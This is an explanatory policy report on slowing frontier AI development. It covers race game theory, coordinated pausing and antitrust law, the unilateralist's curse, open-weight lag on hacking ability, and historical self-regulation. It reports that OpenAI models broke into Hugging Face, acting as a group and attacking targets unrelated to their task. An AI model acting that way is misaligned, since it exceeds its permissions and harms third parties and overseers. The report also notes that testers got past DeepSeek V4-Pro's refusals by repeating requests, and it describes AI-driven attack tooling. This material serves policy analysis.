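In the original game, releasing is worth 1 point more than holding back however likely the rival is to hold back, so trust makes no difference unless the payoffs change. Suppose that angry customers reduce the reward for releasing alone from 4 to 2. Holding back is then better if the rival holds back (3 against 2), but releasing is still better if the rival releases (1 against 0). A company should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to do so. An honest announcement or a trusted inspector can then change the company's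 decision.

Askell and colleagues argue that drug companies, which also gain by being first, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers have made failures expensive enough to deter it. They expect these pressures to be weaker for AI. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it has, so it may give too little attention to a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets.

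Being first may be worth less than people assume. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and if entering later is usually better, companies have less reason to rush.

But they warn that very rapid progress would make the situation more like a single round, since one company could get so far ahead that its rivals couldn't retaliate. The threat of retaliation would then be weakest during the fastest progress, when restraint would matter most.

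### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition then pushes others to adopt it. In terms of the game, employees, customers and journalists reward the company that holds back, which reduces the advantage of releasing.

Amodei's main evidence in his second essay on pacing comes from hiring. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. "Almost without fail", he says, those companies become much more interested in it once a few candidates have told them. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

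The evidence is plausible, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it. Outsiders can check the case of embedded evaluators. Within hours, Altman promised to follow Anthropic's example, and OpenAI had done so by mid-November. The theory predicts this, but admitting evaluators costs much less than holding back a profitable model, and rivals may be slower to copy a practice that loses them sales.

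Amodei concedes that the strategy has a drawback. A company does more to improve its rivals' practices if it leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. Mowshowitz thinks this drawback outweighs the benefit. He argues that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate". He also notes that Amodei admits a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead.

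In the race model, when all companies know each other's capabilities, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is. A careful company that catches up with a careless leader may therefore make the leader more careless, even as it sets a better example.

Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but suspects it could mislead. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about it. He still thinks the effects are usually good. He disagrees more deeply with Amodei's claim that good management and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without arguing for it. If that claim is wrong, companies could all reach Anthropic's standard and still be in danger. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart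 from the economic and social ones.

### Why Amodei asked for a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

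He had not supported earlier calls for a pause, such as the 2023 open letter, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. They can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so they could now use the extra time. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm it, without stopping training altogether.

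His plan had three steps. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own. That step matters in the two-company game because trust and the threat of retaliation can work only if each company can see whether the other is holding back.

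OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, already held a similar view. Three days before the essay was published, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as believing that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

The other chief executives endorsed less on September 12 than the headlines suggested, and none of them set a speed limit or a date. Musk's agreement committed him to nothing, though Berkowitz notes he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Altman made the only new commitment, which was to admit evaluators. Hassabis cautioned that "the details need working through".

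Altman soon added that he would welcome a federal framework of safety standards, but that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Any company can invite in the evaluators without waiting for a law. A long slowdown is harder to undertake alone, because a company that slows first may lose its place to one that doesn't.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objected that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to go public. Karpf's shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), criticised the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. Bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties on the bank, but an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

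By November Amodei was asking for legislation that would partly address this problem. His second essay proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of frontier development. He had wanted mandatory testing since June, and the September essay had already asked governments to make other companies admit evaluators. He still believed in the race to the top, but he also called the race to the bottom "very real". A law would apply to every company at once, including those whose recruits and customers don't care about safety.

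He also wants to keep existing penalties. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he argues that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government's, and that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points and adds that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

Events between the two essays had also made voluntary restraint less promising. Basu summarized the White House accord of September 29 as "police yourselves", and in October the Trump administration rejected the companies' request for permission to slow down together.

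### How much time does the lead over China buy?

Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese developers could continue. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over Chinese developers allows, because a longer delay would let projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "pull ahead". David Sacks used the same point to argue against slowing down at all.

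Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. But he puts the American lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If American companies delayed those models by a year, they would lose all of that lead, and a two-year delay would leave them at least a year behind.

One way to reduce competitive pressure is to lengthen the lead over Chinese developers. Amodei supports controls on exporting advanced chips to China, and according to Mowshowitz he asks Congress to pass three bills to restrain Chinese developers. Another way is an agreement with China, which according to ABC News Amodei thinks could take several forms. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, possibly through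 a global standards body. The hardest would limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares this limit to treaties that capped nuclear missiles but left each side enough to deter the other.

The United States and China have so far agreed on little that could lead to mutual restraint. In the second essay, Amodei welcomed an agreement between the White House and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help the two countries trust each other, but it doesn't slow AI development in either country.

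Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so his group thinks an international deal is probably necessary, and criticises Amodei for mentioning it so little in November. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. Under this plan, if China refused, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

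The disagreement is partly about what Chinese leaders would do, which neither side can know. An American pause might persuade them that the danger is real, or they might see it as a chance to win. In the race model, a company that regards a Chinese victory as nearly as bad as a disaster has an enmity close to 1 and will accept large risks to avoid losing. An agreement that made a rival's success less frightening would therefore improve safety even if nobody slowed down.

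### Coordinated pausing and the antitrust problem

If no company will stop alone, they could agree in advance to stop together. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
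4. The developer investigates the capability and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes once the models reach an agreed level of safety.

During a pause, developers would stop training and releasing similar models, restrict access to those already on sale, and publish no related research. They also could not publish the weights of frontier models, because they could not restrict access to them later.

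The third step changes the two-company game, since a company that stops because of a dangerous result no longer loses the market to its rivals, who have to stop too. But a company that is behind might be tempted to trigger a pause to catch up, and one that is ahead might do so to hold back its competitors. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and whistleblower protection as defences against this.

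Some people argued in 2023 that fears of China catching up during a pause were overblown, partly because Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that this no longer holds. Their other arguments, that pauses would be short and that Chinese companies lack advanced chips, are still somewhat persuasive.

The scheme comes in four versions. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, considers how each would fare under American antitrust law, which protects competition:

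| Version | Who enforces the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Low |
| Developers sign an agreement | The developers, through penalties in the contract | High |
| Each developer signs with the same auditor | The auditor | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| A law requires the pause | A regulator | Mostly disappears |

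The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. A pause agreed between AI developers could count as an agreement to limit output, because they would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

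An agreement between AI developers to limit dangerous capabilities might break antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. Felstead describes a case in which an association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. A court might treat AI differently, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on third parties. But a company that tested this in court would risk years of lawsuits and damages of three times the harm caused by the agreement.

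Firm commitments, compliance checks and punishments for cheating would help a pause work by giving each company reason to believe that the others had stopped. But they would also help a court conclude that the companies had made an illegal agreement.

Nine days after the statements of September 12, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. By Felstead's reasoning, a company that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the public statements reflected an agreement. But a suit so soon after the statements gives company lawyers a reason to advise against anything more specific.

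AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more regulation while seeking exemptions from existing law (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse".

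The two requests are more consistent than Ferguson suggests, because a law and a binding agreement would both stop a careful company from losing to a careless one. But a regulator would set the terms under a law, while a broad exemption would let the companies set them, and they could also use their meetings to delay products for profit. That is a good reason to refuse a broad exemption, though not necessarily a narrow one.

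Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for much of their joint safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether current principles are enough or regulators should issue clearer guidance. Sharing a method for testing models would not stop a race. Agreeing when to release them would, but that is harder to defend under antitrust law.

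Felstead also opposes a general exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and he would like them to explain when a safety pause would get a full hearing instead of automatic condemnation. He thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their models cross defined thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Under current antitrust law, companies can safely pause only if each remains free to resume.

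## What happens when a few developers do not hold back?

Competition can push a company into releasing a capability it would rather withhold. But a dangerous capability can also be released when nobody is competing and every developer means well. If many developers are able to release it, it can become public because just one underestimates the danger.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem and worked out its mathematics. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought one or two dozen rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not. Austin's rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, so everyone else's restraint made no difference.

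Suppose *n* developers can each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a probability *p* of doing so. One developer holds back with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Developers able to release | Chance of a release if *p* is 1% | Chance of a release if *p* is 5% |
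|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

Even if all fifty developers are 99 percent likely to hold back, the model has a 39 percent chance of getting out.

Bostrom and colleagues show that honest mistakes are enough to cause a harmful release. In their model, each developer estimates how much good or harm a release would do, and releases only if it expects good. The estimates contain random errors that are as likely to be too high as too low. If the release would actually do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, a single developer has a 16 percent chance of judging it good. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 percent. The average of their estimates would be more accurate than a typical single estimate, but the most optimistic developer determines whether the release happens. That developer's estimate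 is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group.

This is awkward for the argument from good engineers. Nobody in the model is greedy or biased, and harmful releases still happen too often.

Developers who know about the problem can correct for it by asking what they would conclude if they were the only developer in favour. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of two developers should release only if its own estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four developers, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* makes the related objection that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group whose members act separately. But the correction works only for developers who doubt their own judgement, and the one most likely to release a dangerous model is probably the least likely to doubt its own.

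### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that developers decide independently, but they read the same research and often run similar tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one time in ten a flawed test makes a dangerous model look safe to everybody. Each developer then has a 41 percent chance of releasing it, compared with 1 percent the rest of the time. The average is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of twenty developers releases the model falls from 64 to 26 percent. When the flawed test does mislead everybody, however, several developers are likely to release the model at once.

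Differences between developers, by contrast, raise the chance of a release. If nineteen would never release the model and the twentieth certainly would, the average chance is again 5 percent, but a release is certain. For independent developers with a given average, the formula gives the lowest possible chance of a release. Developers also react to one another, and one that expects a rival to release may decide that it has little to lose by going first.

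How much a single release matters depends on the kind of harm. When a chatbot encourages a teenager's delusions, most of the harm stays with that company's users, so if nine companies out of ten are careful, people who use only those nine are protected. With attack software, the tenth company can undo the restraint of the other nine. A release does little harm if an equally capable model is already public, as was the case when OpenAI finally published the full GPT-2. It also does less harm if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can withdraw it quickly.

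### Deepfake software and its maintainers

Volunteers build many AI tools and publish the code for anyone to use and change. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed eleven people from one such project, a tool for making *deepfakes*, videos that replace one person's likeness with another's. A 2019 study had found that 96 percent of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent. The researchers chose this project because it had publicly opposed such uses, so its maintainers were probably more careful than most.

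The maintainers refused to help anyone who wanted to make such material. Users who even discussed sexual content in the project's chat room faced an immediate ban. More than 500 people were often online in the project's forums at once, many of them giving or looking for technical help. A ban cut an abuser off from that help, but the abuser still had the software.

The project's leaders had discussed stronger measures, such as a filter to block pornographic images or a watermark to identify each video as a fake. Many interviewees saw no point in them, because any user could edit the code and "just rip it out again". One leader thought a filter would backfire because somebody would copy the project without it, and users would move to the copy, which would have no ethical rules or moderators. Another participant pointed out that some deepfake apps do filter nudity, because they process pictures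 on their own servers and users never get the code.

The licence, which the project's leaders had chosen, was another obstacle. It let people use the software for any purpose, and contributors believed they could no longer impose a stricter one. Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open source project from being used for evil?* (2022) explains why much of the open-source movement rejects, on principle, limits on how software is used. The Free Software Foundation argues that a licence should not forbid even the use of software for torture, because nobody could enforce the ban. It also argues that if the ban were enforceable, other programmers would write bans of their own, for example on use in war or meat production, until nobody could comply with them all.

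Several of the people Widder and colleagues interviewed believed that quitting would achieve nothing because other tools did the same job. One leader said this even about a probable attempt to influence an election with the project's software. He may well have been right about that attempt, but the maintainers of every rival tool can make the same argument, and all the tools stay available as long as they all do.

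### Thirty-four thousand models of real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 variants of open image generators that uploaders had labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. Most are small sets of extra parameters that enable an existing image generator to depict a particular person. Making one takes as few as 20 pictures, about 15 minutes and a powerful home computer. One variant labelled "Celebrity" depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of about 2,000 deepfake variants that the researchers examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women.

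Only some of these variants are for making pornography. Uploaders tagged about 15 percent of them "sexy" and far fewer "nude". The true share is probably higher, because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such tags.

The whole collection came from only 2,804 people. Nearly half had shared a single variant, while one person had shared 975. A company can also make such people more productive by publishing a better model. In August 2024 Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image generator that users could adapt cheaply, and uploads of celebrity variants jumped that month. By December, 44 percent of the Flux variants the researchers sampled from Civitai depicted identifiable people.

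Hosting websites can refuse to distribute a file, a power the deepfake tool's maintainers lacked. Hugging Face, whose rules forbid content published without the consent of the people in it, had 197 deepfake variants in the closer sample. Civitai, which did not explicitly forbid such models, had 1,884. The two sites attract different users, so their rules may explain only part of the gap. But Civitai did ban realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there made for that purpose. The site also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models designed to produce child sexual abuse material. Those uploaders may have gone elsewhere, though a private group reaches fewer people than a popular website.

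### Biology models and the case of Evo 2

Few developers of specialised biology models report any safeguards. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025) describes a database of more than 360 such models that they compiled for the research group Epoch AI. Fewer than 3 percent had any safeguard, although the most capable models tended to have more.

A larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and finds that 3.2 percent had safeguards. The rate was 95 percent among general frontier models from the large AI companies and 1.4 percent among all the others. Universities build most of the models in the survey and face much less commercial pressure than OpenAI or Anthropic, so competition for customers cannot be the main reason for the difference.

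The survey probably makes the problem look worse than it is. Around half of the models design proteins or small molecules, which is mostly useful for medicine, and many would be little help to someone making a weapon. Epoch AI used language models to search published papers for safeguards, so it would have missed any that the papers left out. Only about 23 percent of the models had publicly available weights. Still, the share of models with safeguards matters less than the harm that the most dangerous model without them could do. Models that predict how easily a virus spreads or resists drugs are a small part of the survey but among the most relevant to biological weapons.

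The Arc Institute assessed the risks of Evo 2, its 40-billion-parameter DNA model, before release and left certain viral sequences out of the training data. No law required this, and the omission presumably made the model less useful to scientists who study those viruses, so it does well on the tests of whether restraint was voluntary and whether it meant giving something up.

How much danger the filter removed is less clear. Epoch AI did not assess how well any of the safeguards worked, but it warns that when a model's weights are public, as Evo 2's are, users can train it on the missing data and recover the capability. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models on filtered data, and these withstood a good deal of such retraining, but those results came from text about biology and may not carry over to DNA. The missing data is also not especially rare, since at least 38 models in the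 survey were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. Someone who wants a model trained on dangerous viruses may be able to retrain Evo 2 or use one that a less careful developer has already built.

### How long does a lead last?

At first, only a few companies can build a model with a new frontier capability, so *n* in the formula is small. *n* grows as others catch up. Once one of them publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the leaders' restraint no longer keeps the capability from anyone who can run that model.

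Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model became available to download. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3, 93 days had passed since a closed model first reached its score. Ergo, an open-weight model from Amazon, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. Several earlier flagship models were about two to six months behind.

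The real gap may be wider, because companies could have had equally good models in private before they released them. Open models may also look better on public tests than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared scores on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

General scores are also a poor guide to a particular danger. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of models' hacking ability, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

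The strongest open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models that were four months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The simulation had no defenders, so it does not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. The models' own safeguards did little to hinder the testing. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, refused a task, the testers asked again until it complied.

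Later measurements are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. One open developer's caution does not necessarily lengthen the gap. For example, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash was better at hacking than the filtered Kimi.

The lag in these figures limits how much time defenders gain when the leading developers hold back. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and an open-weight model matches it in June. Defenders have five months to prepare if the company gives them access immediately, but only two if it spends the first three months testing the model in private. Withholding a model from the public is therefore most useful when defenders get it early, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos Preview. If open models stayed four to seven months behind, they would have matched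 Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen.

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000. Open-weight models can therefore shorten the time defenders have to deliver a fix, as well as the time they have to find the flaw.

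### The attacks of autumn 2026

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that, as of September 22, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but attacks had not risen comparably. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers had begun using programs that direct an AI model through an attack, which security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. The attackers ran these programs with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", the latter being traders who sell access to closed models without permission.

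This is good evidence that attackers look for models with few controls. It does not show that open models caused the whole rise, because the resellers' customers were using closed ones. A company that keeps its weights private can at least cut off a reseller when it finds one, but nobody can cut off access to a model that people have already downloaded.

The NCSC also said that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, and the attacks were easy to detect, at least for now. The damage so far is therefore milder than Anthropic feared when it withheld Mythos Preview. But many organisations neglect ordinary security, and attackers now have time to try many more of them.

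### The case for open release

Most of the benefits of open-weight models have nothing to do with dangerous capabilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model that runs offline on a phone to diagnose cassava diseases. AISI adds that organisations can run open models without sending their data to a supplier, that no supplier can change or withdraw a model they depend on, and that some safety research requires access to the weights.

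Defenders use open models too. In the year's best-known incident, the July break-in by OpenAI's closed models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic also quoted in the article, thinks this is overstated because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind, since Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an emergency and most hospitals don't.

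Making release too difficult also carries a danger. Bostrom and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which any member of a group can block an action that would benefit everyone. If each of twenty developers could veto a release, and each had a 5 percent chance of mistakenly objecting to a good one, 64 percent of good releases would be blocked. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

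These arguments count heavily against restricting open models in general, but less against delaying the few that could help someone break into company networks or make a biological weapon. Such a delay would not affect a model that diagnoses cassava disease on a phone. Publishing a frontier model's weights six months later would keep many of the benefits and give defenders time to prepare, although organisations without access to a closed model would have to wait.

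A voluntary delay of this kind would work only if every developer near the frontier took part, including those that have promised nothing. Current arrangements do not cover all of them. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks covers certain closed frontier models, but apparently not yet open ones.

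## How has self-regulation worked in other fields?

People in other fields have also tried to restrain dangerous work before a law required it, with very different results. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret, biologists postponed some genetic experiments, chemical companies signed a code of conduct, and nuclear power companies set up their own inspections.

### Nuclear fission, 1939–40

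In January 1939, physicists learned that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep such findings from Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) reconstructed what happened from the physicists' letters, telegrams and recollections.

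Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, at first answered Szilard with "Nuts!" He thought publishing results was basic to scientific morality, but in March he accepted a majority decision to delay Columbia's papers. Under Szilard's plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, and the journals would record who had discovered what first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

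The plan failed because one laboratory refused. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had already published evidence that fission releases neutrons, and in early April it cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". The team had apparently read an American press release that mistakenly credited a Washington group with the same discovery. The Washington group had seen a different, harmless effect.

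Joliot's team had other reasons to publish. Joliot disliked secrecy, and the request seemed to come from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics department. The French doubted that every laboratory would comply. They feared that if they kept quiet and a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. On April 22 they published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments, and both countries started official research programmes.

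A second attempt worked a year later, after war had broken out in Europe. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a reactor. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret, and this time a senior colleague persuaded Fermi to agree. German scientists then measured carbon's absorption wrongly, gave up on it, and never obtained enough heavy water, the rare alternative. In June 1940, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. The editors agreed, and within weeks the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account, describes the arrangement as "purely voluntary" and very successful.

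Breit's committee could not punish anyone, but it had little need to, because nearly all important American physics papers went through a few editors who could decline to print them. AI companies, by contrast, can release a model without an editor's permission.

The physicists also kept doing the research and withheld only their publications. One of the papers they kept secret described the route to plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. An AI company that withholds a model while training a better one is in a similar position.

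### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that they might give harmless bacteria the genes to produce toxins, resist antibiotics or cause cancer. In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, not just to stop publishing as Szilard's group had done. Many scientists objected, but Berg writes in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004) that everyone observed the moratorium. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

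The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, about 150 people, including lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions that became stricter as the possible hazard rose. They advised against a few experiments altogether.

Funding rules soon gave this advice force. In the 1974 letter, scientists had asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, which it did that October. The committee met right after the conference and recommended that NIH use the Asilomar proposals until it had written its own guidelines. NIH issued those in mid-1976, less than a year and a half after the conference, and laboratories that broke them risked losing their grants. Scientists had therefore relied on goodwill alone for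 about two years at most, and many of them depended on NIH for funding.

Berg says the effort succeeded partly because the scientists raised the alarm themselves, which won the public's trust. They also wanted to write the rules before someone else did. He doubts the same approach would work for issues "beset with economic self-interest" or deep ethical conflict.

Commercial interest in recombinant DNA was only beginning. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But nobody was yet selling a drug made with these techniques, so no company lost customers by waiting seven months. AI developers, by contrast, already have billions of dollars in revenue to protect.

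Critics have also faulted Asilomar for ignoring biological weapons. Berg replies that such misuse was still far off and that the conference had to deal with the immediate risk of accidents. Asilomar is therefore a better precedent for preventing an AI model from escaping a test than for keeping one away from criminals. Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. The moratorium was a reasonable response to what scientists knew in 1974, but it probably prevented little harm.

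### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, created a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to adopt it.

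The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code required members to keep reducing waste but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress every year. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association had never expelled a company for falling short, partly because antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

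*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution. It tracked the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

They first weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit in that year, and calculated

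relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

A positive score means that a facility was dirtier than expected. The score compares emissions with what was expected because a well-run large factory making a dirty product may still emit more than a badly run small one. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's facilities, giving larger facilities more weight.

Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to belong to the programme. So were large companies, well-known companies and those that concentrated on chemicals, all of which had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation.

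After joining Responsible Care, companies reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison was a weak test because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' reductions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed them.

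The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, and fell faster after 1990 than before. But the acceleration came from non-members, while members improved at about their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

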